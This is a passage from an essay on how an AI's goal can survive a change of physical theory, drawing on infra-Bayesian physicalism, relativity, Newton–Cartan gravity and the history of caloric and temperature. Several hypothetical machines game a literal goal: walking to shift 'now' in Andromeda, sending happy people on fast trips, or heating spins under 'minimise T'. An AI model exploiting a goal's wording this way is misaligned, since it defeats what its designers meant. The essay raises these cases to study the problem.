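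Everything then depends on which programs the universe runs. In the AXRP podcast episode *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy explains a test for this. It compares what a hypothesis predicts for the physical world if a program outputs 0 with what it predicts if the program outputs 1. If the predictions are the same, there is no reason to say that the universe runs the program. If they have no outcome in common, the universe certainly runs it. If they overlap by 30 per cent, the probability that it does is at least 70 per cent. This is a lower limit because a closer look at the world might reveal further computations.

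To build a diamond maximiser, one picks a theory of physics in which "diamond" has a clear meaning and writes the program that computes how a universe develops under that theory. A history containing diamonds counts as real if the actual universe runs the computations behind it. A world of nuclei and electrons can presumably run them as well as a world of fundamental atoms can, so the agent need not look for an outside universe. Kosoy and Appel had considered a direct map from each hypothesis to the ontology of the goal, much like de Blanc's φ. They rejected it partly because absurd hypotheses can then be stated briefly. Once "paperclip" is in the vocabulary, it takes little more to say that a constant of nature doubles when all paperclips are red.

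This is the nearest thing to a formal treatment of the diamond case, but it is incomplete. The published mathematics covers only finite sets, and Kosoy and Appel don't know what to do if the theory that defines diamond involves chance. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* extends the framework to quantum physics and calls it "still somewhat tentative". The question of isotopes also remains open. One could define diamond by its chemical properties in classical physics or by its molecular structure in quantum mechanics, and Kosoy and Appel say the choice is "simply a matter of definition".

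The original framework also requires that running more computations never makes things worse. This is compatible with a diamond maximiser's goal, since an extra diamond never makes an outcome worse by that goal, but people can imagine worlds that are worse than nothing. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* gives new definitions that drop this requirement.

Simulations are a harder problem for anyone who wants actual diamonds. A computer simulating a diamond in enough detail also seems to run the right computations, so this agent would apparently accept the simulation as a diamond. AIXI-atomic made the opposite mistake, dismissing every diamond in our world as a simulation. Kosoy and Appel's utility calculation also depends only on the best history that the universe realises, so one simulated planet of diamond might give the agent as much utility as a real one.

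## Momentum, gravity and "now" after relativity

The diamond agent had no worked-out translation between its old physics and its new one. Physicists do have one between Newton's physics and Einstein's, and they know how large its errors are. Some of Newton's concepts translate almost unchanged, but the idea of a single present moment for everyone translates much less well.

### Momentum

In Newton's mechanics, a body of mass m moving at speed v has momentum m·v. In special relativity, Einstein's 1905 theory of motion without gravity, its momentum is γ·m·v. Here γ is the Lorentz factor, 1/√(1 − v²/c²), and c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second. The factor can be written as a sum:

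γ = 1 + (1/2)·(v/c)² + (3/8)·(v/c)⁴ + (5/16)·(v/c)⁶ + …

Keeping only the 1 gives Newton's formula, so the rest of the sum is Newton's error.

| Speed | Relativistic momentum exceeds Newton's by |
|---|---|
| 300 m/s, a little faster than an airliner | 5 parts in 10¹³ |
| 30 km/s, the earth in its orbit | 5 parts in 10⁹ |
| a tenth of light speed | 0.5% |
| half of light speed | 15% |
| nine tenths of light speed | 129% |

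The speed at which Newton's formula for momentum, m·v, becomes too inaccurate depends on the acceptable error. The formula is accurate to within 1 per cent up to about 14 per cent of light speed, but to within one part in a million only up to about 420 kilometres per second. The error also depends on the quantity being calculated. At a tenth of light speed, Newton's formulas are off by about 0.5 per cent for momentum and about 0.8 per cent for kinetic energy.

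The ratio of relativistic to Newtonian momentum approaches 1 as (v/c)² shrinks. This ratio is more informative than the values of the two momenta as v goes to zero, because both then vanish, and so would a wrong formula such as 100·m·v. Ricci (2015), in *Intertheoretic Relations in Context*, uses this example to argue that a mathematical limit isn't enough for a reduction, because one also has to ask what the shrinking quantity represents in the world. Here it represents bodies that are slow compared with light, which are common.

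Galileo's law of falling bodies survives in the same approximate way. If R is the earth's radius and g the acceleration at the surface, Newton's theory gives an acceleration at height h of

g·R²/(R + h)² ≈ g·(1 − 2h/R)

The correction 2h/R is the small discrepancy mentioned earlier. Without air, a ball dropped from 100 metres would land about 0.06 milliseconds later than Galileo's law predicts. Galileo's law and the corrected law contradict each other, so only the corrected one follows from Newton's theory. Nagel accepted this in 1970 and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argued that the extra assumptions his account of reduction already allowed could include approximations.

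### Did "mass" change its meaning?

Newtonian mechanics and relativity both use the letter m in the formula for momentum, but Feyerabend denied that it means the same thing in both, as he did for "temperature". In Newton's theory, mass is a property of the body alone, while in the version of relativity Feyerabend discussed, it is a relation between the body and whoever measures it. He held that a theory "infects" all the words used in it, even those that describe observations, and he called two theories incommensurable when the meanings of their words differ in this way.

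He was right that something changed. Newton's mass is the same for every observer, and the mass of a whole is the sum of the masses of its parts. In relativity, no single quantity has both properties. A body's rest mass, m, is the same for every observer, but the rest masses of the parts need not sum to the rest mass of the whole. If two one-kilogram lumps, each moving at 60 per cent of light speed, collide head-on and stick together with nothing escaping, the resulting lump has a rest mass of 2.5 kilograms. The quantity γ·m does sum correctly (1.25 and 1.25 make 2.5), but it depends on how fast the observer is moving. "Mass" has therefore split into two concepts, much as "the third place" did in the corridor.

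Nagel replied in 1970 with a criticism that the Stanford Encyclopedia calls incisive. If every word took its whole meaning from its theory, Newton's and Einstein's meanings of "mass" would be as unrelated as the meanings of "bank" in "river bank" and "savings bank", and the two theories couldn't disagree. But they do disagree, and experiments can decide between them. To bend the path of a particle moving at nine tenths of light speed by a given amount, a magnet must be more than twice as strong as Newton's formula implies, and physicists can measure the bend without first deciding what "mass" means.

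The reply shows that the theories can be compared, but not that the whole concept carried over from one to the other. For most goals this makes no difference. If the two lumps collide at 300 metres per second, their combined rest mass grows by about a billionth of a gram, so a buyer of gold doesn't need to specify which mass they are paying for.

### One present moment for everyone

In Newton's physics, all observers agree on whether two events happen at the same time, however far apart the events are. In special relativity, the answer depends on how the observer is moving.

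Imagine a railway carriage of length L passing a platform at speed v. A lamp in the middle of the carriage flashes, and for the passengers the light reaches both end walls at the same moment. Someone on the platform also finds that the light travels at c in both directions, which is where relativity departs from Newton. But from the platform, the rear wall is moving towards the light and the front wall away from it, so the light reaches the front later, by

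(L/2)/(c − v) − (L/2)/(c + v) = v·L/(c² − v²) ≈ v·L/c²

Two events that are simultaneous for the passengers are therefore v·L/c² apart in time for the person on the platform. The same shift, v·Δx/c², applies to any two events a distance Δx apart along the line of motion, when v is small compared with c.

| Distance | Shift at 1 m/s, a slow walk | Shift at 30 km/s |
|---|---|---|
| across the earth | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ seconds | 4 millionths of a second |
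| to the nearest star | 0.4 seconds | nearly 4 hours |
| across our galaxy | 3 hours | 10 years |
| to the Andromeda galaxy | 3 days | 250 years |

Suppose a machine's goal is to maximise total happiness now. On Earth, relativity doesn't make this goal any less clear. A nerve cell takes about a thousandth of a second to fire, so nobody's happiness changes in 10⁻¹⁰ seconds, and machines moving relative to each other can still get the same total.

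Suppose that people have settled a planet in Andromeda, with as many births and deaths as the earth has. A person standing still here and a person walking towards Andromeda disagree by three days about what is happening there "now". In three days about a million people are born there and half a million die, so the two observers count different people, even if their totals are nearly the same. If a disaster destroys the settlement during those three days, only one of them counts its billions of inhabitants as alive now.

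Nothing the machine does can affect any of this, because no influence travels faster than light and Andromeda is 2.5 million light years away. Happiness there should therefore have no effect on its decisions, just as a constant term had none for the agent that believed only in atoms. But it does have an effect if "now" depends on the machine's own motion. Walking towards Andromeda shifts the machine's "now" there to a later date. If the machine expects the settlement to be growing, it can raise its score by walking, without making anyone happier.

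### Four ways to restate "now"

The blog post *ontological crises* (2018) describes a similar case, chosen so that the right answer is unclear. A programmer who thinks in Newtonian terms tells an AI that only people who exist at present matter, and then dies before anyone can correct the rule. Later, people spread to other galaxies. If the AI defines "at present" by its own state of motion, copies of it moving at different speeds may disagree by centuries about when a distant person starts to count, even though they agree about all the facts. For a machine on the equator, even the earth's rotation shifts the present in Andromeda by nearly three years in each direction every day.

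The post lists several options, four of which restate "already born". Two of these four use light cones. An event's past light cone contains everything that could have sent it a signal, and its future light cone contains everything it could send a signal to.

| Who counts | Latest birth in Andromeda that counts | Depends on the AI's motion? |
|---|---|---|
| people born by "now" as the AI's own motion defines it | around the present, give or take centuries | yes |
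| people born by "now" in one agreed standard frame | around the present, by convention | no |
| people born inside the AI's past light cone | 2.5 million years ago | no |
| people born outside the AI's future light cone | 2.5 million years from now | no |

All four rules are reasonable translations of Newton's concept. If light were infinitely fast they would be the same rule, and on the earth they differ by less than a tenth of a second. In Andromeda, the past and future light cones are five million years apart. We can't choose between the rules by checking that they agree with the old concept where it worked, so we have to ask what the rule was for. The past light cone makes sense if people aren't real until someone could have observed them, and the future light cone makes sense if what matters is whether we can still affect someone's birth. The post's author doubts that either idea is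 what attracts people to the view.

The author thinks the AI's own frame is closest to what the programmer meant. A commenter prefers the standard frame, because a Newtonian programmer would have assumed that one frame was the true one. The commenter seems right, since it was central to the old "now" that everyone shared it. Someone still has to choose the frame, and an obvious candidate is the one in which the radiation left over from the big bang looks equally warm in every direction. The sun moves through that frame at about 370 kilometres per second, so choosing it over the sun's own frame shifts which moment in Andromeda counts as "now" by roughly two thousand years.

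Philosophers called A-theorists hold that one moment really is the present. Turner (2016) explains in *Why Special Relativity is a Problem for the A-Theory* that this view seems to require absolute simultaneity, which relativity is supposed to rule out. Several philosophers resist the argument, but even if there is a true present that no experiment can detect, the machine would have no way to find it.

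The other remedy is to state the goal without "now". Economists and philosophers have found the same difficulty in rules that weigh when something happens. In *The economics of relativity* (2006), Tyler Cowen uses it to argue against discounting people's welfare by date, since it would be odd to care less about astronauts the faster they travel. *Utilitarianism and Relativity Realism*, a forum post, derives a paradox from the common view that an improvement in well-being is better the sooner it comes. If two improvements are far enough apart in space, observers moving relative to each other can disagree about which comes sooner.

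The problem is worse in an infinite universe, where a simple total may not exist. Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan propose adding up value outwards in some order and ranking one world above another if its running total eventually stays higher. The natural order is by position in space and time, but *Infinite, invariant, impartial consequentialism* points out that this order depends on the observer's speed, so a change in speed could reverse a moral judgement. Marcus Pivato's *Cesàro average utilitarianism in relativistic spacetime* (2023) starts by requiring that the ranking of outcomes be the same for observers at every position and velocity.

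A version of the goal that meets this requirement would add up all the happiness our machine can still affect, timing each person's happiness by that person's own clock. If the machine used clocks on Earth instead, it could raise its total just by sending happy people on fast trips, because an hour of joy aboard a ship at nine tenths of light speed lasts 2.3 hours by those clocks. But the new goal counts people who don't exist yet, and someone who asked for happiness "now" may have wanted to leave them out.

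### Newton's gravity, rewritten

General relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity, was harder to connect with Newton's. For Newton, gravity is a force that pulls bodies off their straight paths. General relativity has no such force, and a falling body follows the straightest path through curved spacetime. *The Newtonian Limit of Geometrostatics* (2012) adds the technical obstacle that the usual form of Newton's theory depends on a choice of coordinates, while Einstein's doesn't.

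The measurement of distance causes trouble too. Relativity has a single rule for measuring times and distances. For two events separated by a time t and a distance x, far from any gravity, the rule is

s² = t² − λ·x²

where λ stands for 1/c². To get back to Newton we let λ go to zero, but then only s² = t² is left, and the rule no longer contains any distances. The quadratic equation at the start lost a root in a similar way, when the term that mattered for it dropped out.

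The solution is to keep a separate rule for distances from the beginning. Élie Cartan and Kurt Friedrichs did this in the 1920s, when they rewrote Newton's theory in the geometrical language of Einstein's. In Newton–Cartan theory, as physicists now call it, time and space have separate measuring rules, and gravity is curvature instead of a force. The link between matter and curvature is

R = 4π·ρ·t

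where R is a measure of curvature, ρ is the density of matter, and t is now the rule for measuring time (R and t are really tables of numbers, and the units make the gravitational constant 1). Jürgen Ehlers then built a "frame theory" that includes both theories of gravity. As Oliynyk and Schmidt (2009), in *Existence of families of spacetimes with a Newtonian limit*, explain, it is equivalent to general relativity when λ is above zero and becomes Newtonian gravity when λ is zero.

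One might object that the theory at the end of the limit was rewritten to fit, since nothing of the kind appears in Newton's own work. *Similarity and Spacetime* (Fletcher 2014), a dissertation that builds on Ehlers's work, partly answers this. Every model of Newton's theory has exactly one counterpart in Cartan's, with the same motions. One can go back from Cartan's to Newton's only under certain conditions, and even then the gravitational potential, from which one calculates the force, isn't completely fixed. So Newton's predictions survive, but "gravitational force" has to be put back in afterwards.

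The rewriting also explained why space in Newton's theory obeys Euclid's geometry, which Newton had simply assumed. Malament found, to his own surprise, that the limit forces space to be Euclidean. It "squeezes out" all the curvature of space, in a phrase of his that *The Classical Limit of Teleparallel Gravity* (2024) quotes. A universe whose space closes up on itself like the surface of a ball therefore has no Newtonian limit as a whole, though small regions of it can still be nearly Newtonian.

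The speed of light is a constant, so letting λ go to zero also needs an interpretation. Fritz Rohrlich thought the limit could only mean a series of imaginary worlds with faster and faster light, which wouldn't explain why Newton's theory works in ours. Fletcher avoids this by changing the unit of length along with λ, so that light has the same speed throughout. A smaller λ then represents slower bodies or weaker gravity in our own world.

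One of his examples is an observer hovering at a distance r from a mass M. The observer feels an acceleration equal to Newton's M/r² divided by √(1 − s/r), where s is the radius of a black hole with that mass. For the earth, s is about 9 millimetres, and Newton's error at the surface is less than one part in a billion. At the surface of a typical neutron star, the true value is about 24 per cent higher than Newton's.

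### Choosing what has to survive

To say that a series of spacetimes approaches a Newtonian one, we need a standard for what counts as getting close. Mathematicians call such a standard a topology. Ehlers in effect compared spacetimes one point at a time, and Fletcher uses an artificial example to show that this can miss something important.

Take a series of spacetimes in which clocks briefly run fast. Further along the series, the burst becomes stronger but also shorter and earlier. At any given moment the burst is eventually over, so the clock rate at that moment approaches Newton's value. But a clock that runs through the whole period always passes through the burst. In the limit it records about 3.5 units of time, where Newton's theory gives 1. (Fletcher's own figure grows without limit, because a square root has dropped out of the calculation, but his conclusion stands either way.)

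Fletcher therefore prefers a stricter topology, which requires the match to hold across every bounded region at once. It preserves quantities such as the time a clock records between two events, and his simplest example, empty spacetime without gravity, still has a Newtonian limit under it. Even stricter topologies apply conditions to the whole of spacetime. If spacetime is unbounded, no series of relativistic spacetimes has a Newtonian limit under them, because relativistic and Newtonian spacetimes would have to match exactly everywhere outside some bounded region, and they never do.

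Whether general relativity reduces to Newton's theory depends partly on which quantities one wants to preserve. In *On the Reduction of General Relativity to Newtonian Gravitation*, Fletcher (2019) explains that choosing a topology means choosing how broad a class of observable quantities must come out nearly right. He argues that this choice has to depend on what one is investigating, though some physicists had hoped that one topology would be correct for every purpose. As of 2014, it was also an open question whether every Newtonian spacetime is the limit of some relativistic ones, though Fletcher conjectured that it is.

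Physicists can change the standard when they turn to a new problem, but the designers of a machine that must carry its goal into a new physics have to decide in advance which quantities the translation should protect. Fletcher's preferred standard would cover the time a person spends happy, which a clock can measure within a bounded region, but it offers no guarantee for the total happiness across an endless universe at one moment.

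## Why physics dropped caloric and kept temperature

Relativity changed what "mass" and "now" mean, but physicists still use both words. Sometimes a concept disappears altogether. Around 1800, most chemists and physicists thought heat was a fluid called caloric. Antoine Lavoisier had included it in his 1789 list of elements, along with oxygen and hydrogen. In this theory, a body's temperature depended on how much free caloric it held. Physicists later dropped caloric, even though the theory had made many correct predictions, but they kept temperature.

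### What the fluid explained

According to caloric theory, caloric had no detectable weight, its particles repelled one another, and nobody could create or destroy it. The theory explained that bodies expand when heated because the added caloric pushes their particles apart, and that melting ice absorbs heat without getting warmer because the caloric combines with the ice. It also explained why a kilogram of water at 80 °C mixed with a kilogram at 20 °C ends up at 50 °C, since the hot water loses as much caloric as the cold water gains.

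Caloric theory also had less obvious successes. Newton's formula for the speed of sound gives 280 metres per second in air at the freezing point, but the true speed is 331. Pierre-Simon Laplace reasoned that a sound wave compresses the air too quickly for heat to escape. He thought the compression released hidden caloric, which warmed the air and made it springier. With modern values for air, his correction multiplies Newton's figure by √1.4, giving 331. In 1824 Sadi Carnot compared a steam engine to a water wheel, driven by caloric falling from a high temperature to a low one. He concluded that the engine's greatest possible efficiency depends only on the two temperatures, which physicists still accept.

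Caloric theory assumed that heat is conserved, and that assumption failed. Count Rumford noticed in the 1790s, while boring cannon, that friction produces heat for as long as the rubbing continues. In the 1840s James Joule measured how much work it takes to produce a given amount of heat. Engines do the reverse, using up heat to produce work. An ideal engine running between 500 and 300 kelvin turns 400 of every 1,000 joules of heat into work and passes on the remaining 600. The engines of Carnot's day turned only a few per cent of their heat into work, so the loss was easy to miss.

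In the ideal engine, heat divided by its temperature is the same going in (1,000/500 = 2) as coming out (600/300 = 2). This ratio measures the flow of entropy, and a few physicists have suggested that entropy is what caloric really was. But when the same heat flows through a metal bar from the hot end to the cold one, the amount of heat doesn't change and the entropy increases.

| | Heat in and out (joules) | Entropy in and out (joules per kelvin) |
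|---|---|---|
| Ideal engine | 1,000 and 600 | 2 and 2 |
| Metal bar | 1,000 and 1,000 | 2 and 3.3 |

Caloric was supposed to be conserved in both cases, but no single quantity is conserved in both. "Mass" also split into two concepts, though those two nearly agree at everyday speeds. Caloric's successors, heat and entropy, behave alike only when temperature differences are small compared with the absolute temperature. Even in the mixed-water case, the cold kilogram gains about 10 per cent more entropy than the hot one loses.

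A goal stated in terms of caloric may remain usable even after physics drops the concept. Someone who tells a machine to keep the caloric in the house wants to save fuel, and the machine can obey by reducing heat loss through the walls. An order to fill the house with as much caloric as possible is harder to translate. It makes no difference which room the machine heats if caloric means energy, but if it means entropy, the machine should start with the coldest room, because a joule adds more entropy there.

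### Matching the predictions is not enough

Kemeny and Oppenheim's standard for reduction can't explain why physics kept temperature and dropped caloric. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the standard requires that the old theory contain terms the new one lacks, that the new theory explain every observation the old one explained, and that the new theory predict more from less data. The molecular theory of heat meets all three conditions. Its basic vocabulary contains neither "caloric" nor "temperature", so the standard doesn't distinguish between them.

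Like phlogiston, caloric therefore counts as reduced even though scientists had overthrown it. According to the encyclopedia, this happens because reduction in this sense doesn't require any link between the structures of the two theories. Without such a link, the new theory can't justify further use of the old one. This slightly understates the case for caloric. Energy is conserved, so heat behaves like a conserved fluid whenever bodies exchange heat without doing work. The old theory was therefore right about mixing water, but it failed for engines because they turn heat into work.

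Schaffner's conditions separate the two concepts better. In the corrected caloric theory, heat is conserved when no work is done. This theory predicts better than the original, identifies what the original left out, and gives exactly the same numbers for mixed water. But Schaffner also requires that every basic term in the corrected theory either appear in the new theory or be linked to it by a bridge law. The corrected theory meets this condition only because it no longer mentions a fluid. Temperature is still in the corrected laws and has a bridge law. So one part of a theory can be reduced while another is replaced. Schaffner later extended his scheme into a "general reduction replacement model".

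### Temperature is not mean kinetic energy

The bridge law for temperature given earlier, K = (3/2)·k·T, holds for the motion of molecules in an ordinary gas, but not for everything that has a temperature. Suppose a closed box at 300 kelvin contains argon gas, a piece of copper and heat radiation from the walls.

| | Mean energy per particle (joules) | As a multiple of kT |
|---|---|---|
| Argon atom | 6.2 × 10⁻²¹ | 1.5 |
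| Photon (particle of light) in the radiation | 1.1 × 10⁻²⁰ | 2.7 |
| Electron carrying current in the copper | 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ | about 160 |

All three are at the same temperature, and no net heat flows between them. The electrons would keep nearly all their energy even if the copper were close to absolute zero, because no two can share a quantum state, so most have to occupy states in which they move fast. A machine that applied the gas law to the radiation would aim for a mean photon energy of 6.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which would bring the radiation to 167 kelvin, or −106 °C.

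Jerry Fodor used this kind of variety in 1974 to argue against reducing the higher-level sciences to physics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, he took Nagel's account as the best available theory of reduction and distinguished types from tokens. Each payment is a physical event (a token), but "payment" may not be a physical type, because coins, banknotes and bank transfers have no interesting physical property in common. A bridge law linking money to physics would be a long list joined by "or", and Fodor denied that such a list could be a law of physics. Lawrence Sklar made a similar argument about temperature in 1993.

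Dizadji-Bahmani and colleagues think the supposed difficulties with Nagel's account either vanish or are substantive philosophical questions rather than decisive objections. In their view, the account doesn't have to settle whether bridge laws state identities or only correlations. If correlations are enough, a list joined by "or" is acceptable. Butterfield agrees in *Emergence, Reduction and Supervenience*, relying on a 1999 paper by Elliott Sober. A deduction can explain a law even if its premises contain many "or"s. And a good explanation in terms of temperature doesn't make the molecular explanation false or unimportant.

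Other philosophers would accept a separate reduction for each item on the list, one for gases, another for radiation and so on. Butterfield doesn't object to this, but Esfeld, Sachse and Soom, in *Marrying the merits of Nagelian reduction and functional reduction*, argue that such local reductions don't amount to the reduction of a theory. Their objection seems right for temperature, because people use temperature mainly to compare things of different kinds. For example, a mercury thermometer can measure the temperature of air, but separate laws for mercury and air don't explain why the two stop exchanging heat when their temperatures are equal.

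### Defining temperature by what it does

The philosopher David Lewis proposed a way to find bridge laws, which *Functionalism as a Species of Reduction* (Butterfield and Gomes, 2020) presents as an improvement on Nagel's account. The old theory specifies a role, such as the typical causes and effects of pain, and the new theory identifies what fills it, such as the firing of certain nerve fibres. If pain is whatever fills the role, and the firing of those fibres fills it, then pain is the firing of those fibres. This argument derives the bridge law, so nobody has to guess it or adopt it as a convention.

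Lewis could also define several terms at once. Someone who believes it is raining takes an umbrella only if they also want to stay dry, so neither the belief nor the wish can be defined by behaviour alone. Lewis's method defines them together, by all their relations to each other and to behaviour. "Heat" and "temperature" are connected in this way too, since a difference in temperature makes heat flow. The method also allows different states to fill the same role in different kinds of thing, so pain might be one state in a human brain and another in a mollusc's.

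Butterfield and Gomes apply the method to pain and to geometry, but temperature suits it even better. The old theory says that two bodies in contact have the same temperature when no net heat flows between them, and that otherwise heat flows from the hotter to the colder. To see what fills this role, let W be the number of ways in which a body's parts can share its energy E, and define its entropy as S = k·ln W. When two bodies touch, the possible arrangements multiply, so their entropies add. If a small amount of energy ε passes from body A to body B, the total entropy changes by

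ε·(dS_B/dE_B − dS_A/dE_A)

The pair is overwhelmingly likely to move towards the energy split with the most arrangements. Energy therefore flows from A to B if B gains more entropy per joule than A loses, and the net flow stops when the two slopes are equal. The slope dS/dE fills the role, except that it is smaller for the hotter body. Turning it upside down gives the definition

1/T = dS/dE

For a gas of N single atoms in a fixed volume, S is (3/2)·N·k·ln E plus a constant. The slope is 3·N·k/(2·E), so the mean energy E/N is (3/2)·k·T, and the old bridge law is a special case. For radiation, S grows as the three-quarter power of E, and the same definition gives a mean energy of 2.7kT per photon. This answers much of Sklar's worry, because what gases and radiation have in common can now be stated in the new theory's own terms. The definition also explains why no net energy flows between different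 kinds of things at equal temperatures. By contrast, nothing fills caloric's role, which required one substance that is conserved both in engines and in metal bars.

### Temperatures below zero that are hotter than infinity

A new definition of an old concept can imply things that the old concept didn't. Butterfield and Gomes call this "over-shooting" and give an example from mathematics. Mathematicians can build the whole numbers out of sets in several ways that all give the correct arithmetic, but the number 1 is a member of the number 3 in only some of them. Some philosophers have concluded that numbers aren't sets, while others, including Gottlob Frege and W. V. Quine, thought such side effects harmless.

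With temperature, the side effects are physical. An example is a set of 100 atomic magnets, called spins, in a magnetic field. Each spin has energy 0 if it points along the field and u if it points against it. The temperatures below come from the approximate formula 1/T = (k/u)·ln((100 − n)/n), where n is the number of spins pointing against the field.

| Spins in the upper state | Number of arrangements | T, in units of u/k |
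|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 0.46 |
| 25 | 2.4 × 10²³ | 0.91 |
| 50 | 1.0 × 10²⁹ | infinite |
| 75 | 2.4 × 10²³ | −0.91 |
| 90 | 1.7 × 10¹³ | −0.46 |

Beyond the halfway point, adding energy reduces the number of arrangements, so the slope and the temperature are negative. This can't happen in a gas, whose atoms can always move faster. In 1951 Edward Purcell and Robert Pound produced a negative temperature in the nuclei of a lithium fluoride crystal by reversing the magnetic field faster than the nuclei could follow, and the state lasted for minutes.

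A body with a negative temperature is hotter than any body with a positive one. It gains entropy by giving energy away, so heat flows out of it into anything at a positive temperature. Nobody who spoke of hot and cold before 1900 had a view about such bodies, but they would have said that heat flows from hot to cold and that a lower reading means colder. These two claims conflict at negative temperatures, and physicists kept the first.

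Suppose a machine has to make a sample of spins as cold as possible, and its makers have restated the goal as "minimise T". The lowest values of T are large negative numbers, which occur when slightly more than half the spins are in the upper state, so the machine would heat the sample. With the goal "minimise −1/T", it would cool the sample, because −1/T rises steadily from cold to hot. The two rules are equivalent for everything with a positive temperature, so no test on ordinary objects would show the difference.

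The definition is in dispute. In 2014 Jörn Dunkel and Stefan Hilbert argued that W should count all the states with energy up to E, which makes every temperature positive. Others replied that two bodies with the same temperature could then still exchange heat. The choice depends on which part of temperature's old role one thinks essential. If temperature is supposed to be used to predict where heat will flow, the usual definition seems better.

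### Counting arrangements requires a choice

In classical mechanics, positions and speeds vary continuously, so a gas has infinitely many possible arrangements. To get a finite number W, physicists divide the possible states into cells and count the cells, which is called coarse-graining. The value of W depends on the size of the cells, which classical mechanics does not determine.

A critic can use this against the hope that a capable machine would find the same concepts as people because those concepts are objective features of the world. People who have that hope often use temperature as an example (in one version it is a "natural latent", roughly a summary that any part of a system reveals and that explains how the parts are related). But temperature is defined in terms of entropy, and entropy depends on a choice that physics doesn't determine. Even the growth of entropy seems to depend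 on such a choice, because the entropy of an exact probability distribution over the states never changes. It grows only after someone blurs the distribution into cells, and observers with different instruments might blur it differently and arrive at different concepts.

The choice of cell size doesn't affect the temperature. Halving the cell for each atom doubles the number of cells per atom, which multiplies the total W by 2 to the power N and increases S by N·k·ln 2. This increase is the same at every energy, so it doesn't change the slope dS/dE, which determines the temperature. *Coarse-graining and symplectic non-squeezing* (2021) calls it troubling that an arbitrary procedure should lead to measurable quantities that don't depend on the arbitrary choices. For temperature, at least, this happens because the constant added to S drops out of the slope. Quantum mechanics also supplies a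 natural cell size through Planck's constant, which limits how precisely a state can fix position and momentum together.

Choosing what to ignore is harder than choosing a cell size. Roman Frigg's *A Field Guide to Recent Work on the Foundations of Statistical Mechanics* (2008) considers two common justifications for ignoring fine detail: that our instruments have limited precision, and that large and small scales are objectively separate. Neither explains why we may blur positions and momenta but not energy.

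In *Is Thermodynamics Subjective?*, Robertson and Prunkl (2023) discuss a case in which two people assign different entropy changes to the same process. A partition divides a box between two very similar gases. Alice has membranes that let through only one of the gases, and Bob can't tell the gases apart. When someone removes the partition, the gases mix. For Alice, the entropy rises by n·R·ln 2, where n is the total amount of gas in moles and R is the gas constant. For Bob, nothing changes. With one mole at 300 kelvin, Alice loses the chance to extract about 1,700 joules of work from the mixing, which Bob could never have done.

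Alice and Bob still agree about the temperature. If the gases are ideal, their entropy values differ by an amount that doesn't depend on the energy, so both find that entropy changes with energy at the same rate. The critic's argument is therefore much stronger against entropy than against temperature, even though temperature is defined in terms of entropy.

### Is entropy in the eye of the beholder?

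Some physicists have accepted that entropy is subjective. In *What Is a Macrostate?*, Cosma Shalizi and Cristopher Moore reply that becoming sufficiently ignorant of an ice cube doesn't make it melt. Most others who reply concede that entropy is relative to something but deny that this makes it a matter of opinion.

Robertson and Prunkl say that entropy is relative to the operations available. They compare it with the time between two events in special relativity, which everyone agrees on once the frame of reference is specified. Similarly, Bob can work out the entropy for someone with Alice's membranes. They also reject James Clerk Maxwell's view that the second law of thermodynamics only reflects human clumsiness. People can now manipulate single molecules, yet the maximum efficiency of engines hasn't changed. In a more recent paper, *Thermodynamics is not subjective, but relational* (2026),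 Jha and Rodríguez-Warnier agree that thermodynamics is relational but reject attempts to secure its objectivity by appealing to quantum probabilities. Robertson and Prunkl had used those probabilities to distinguish heat from work.

The comparison with relativity is a good defence of entropy as a scientific concept, but it is less help when a machine's goal refers to entropy. A machine told to minimise the entropy of a store of gases would need to know whether to separate gases that only Alice can tell apart, just as the machine with a goal about "now" needed someone to choose a reference frame.

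Carlo Rovelli argues in *Is Time's Arrow Perspectival?* (2015) that the way other things interact with a system determines the right coarse-graining for it, leaving no free choice. A piston responds to pressure and not to the position of each molecule, whether or not anyone is watching. But different things can interact with the same system in different ways, and Rovelli accepts that entropy might then increase in opposite directions of time for two of them. In *Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics* (2019), Sheldon Goldstein and his co-authors admit an "anthropomorphic" element in the choice of variables. They hold that once the variables are chosen, entropy gives an objective answer to a question that happens to interest human beings.

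The laws of motion also provide a way to choose variables, because some large-scale variables have a future that depends only on their own present values. From a map of the temperatures in a metal bar, one can calculate the map an hour later without knowing anything else about the atoms. Nobody can do the same for the position of the fastest atom. This test is essentially Rosaler's comparison of two routes, with coarse-graining as the mapping. te Vrugt (2021) points out that physicists have used coarse-graining very successfully to predict how systems approach equilibrium, which would be surprising if their variables were arbitrary.

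A coarse description can also fail this test. In the spin-echo experiment, which Erwin Hahn published in 1950, spins in a magnetic field turn at slightly different rates and get out of step, so their combined signal fades. To someone who records only that signal, the sample looks thoroughly disordered. A radio pulse then brings the spins back into step, and the signal returns. The coarse description gives the wrong forecast because it omits details that affect the later signal.

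Several researchers have tried to turn the idea into a procedure. *Coarse grains* says that no law of nature defines the cells, and then derives them from a system's dynamics. The method usually groups states by position, because the forces between particles mostly act over short distances. Shalizi and Moore start from whatever an observer can measure and prove that those measurements have exactly one coarsest refinement that predicts the future as well as possible. A machine and a person who began with the same measurements should therefore end with the same variables, but the theorem doesn't determine which measurements to start from. *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics* (Ebtekar 2023) uses Péter Gács's definition of entropy, which doesn't require choosing variables such as pressure in advance. Entropy in this sense is roughly the number of bits that a fixed computer needs to pick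 out the cell a system is in. The definition still relies on cells, and for entropy to behave as it should, the future of each cell must depend only on its present.

The argument from dynamics is the most convincing of these replies, because it explains why some coarse-grainings work and others don't. It supports temperature more than it supports entropy in general, and even temperature needs qualification. For the few minutes that Purcell and Pound's nuclei were at a negative temperature, the rest of the crystal was at room temperature, and each temperature predicted the behaviour of its own part. Someone about to pick up the crystal would want to know the temperature of the lattice of atoms, while someone measuring its magnetism would want to know the temperature of the nuclear spins.

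## When two models with the same predictions must share a concept

Physicists learned that temperature would outlast caloric only after they had the new theory of heat. Anyone who wants to give a machine a lasting goal needs to know, before the machine replaces its model, which concepts every good replacement must contain. Philosophers of science have a general principle about this, and two AI alignment researchers have turned part of it into a theorem.

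### Post's principle

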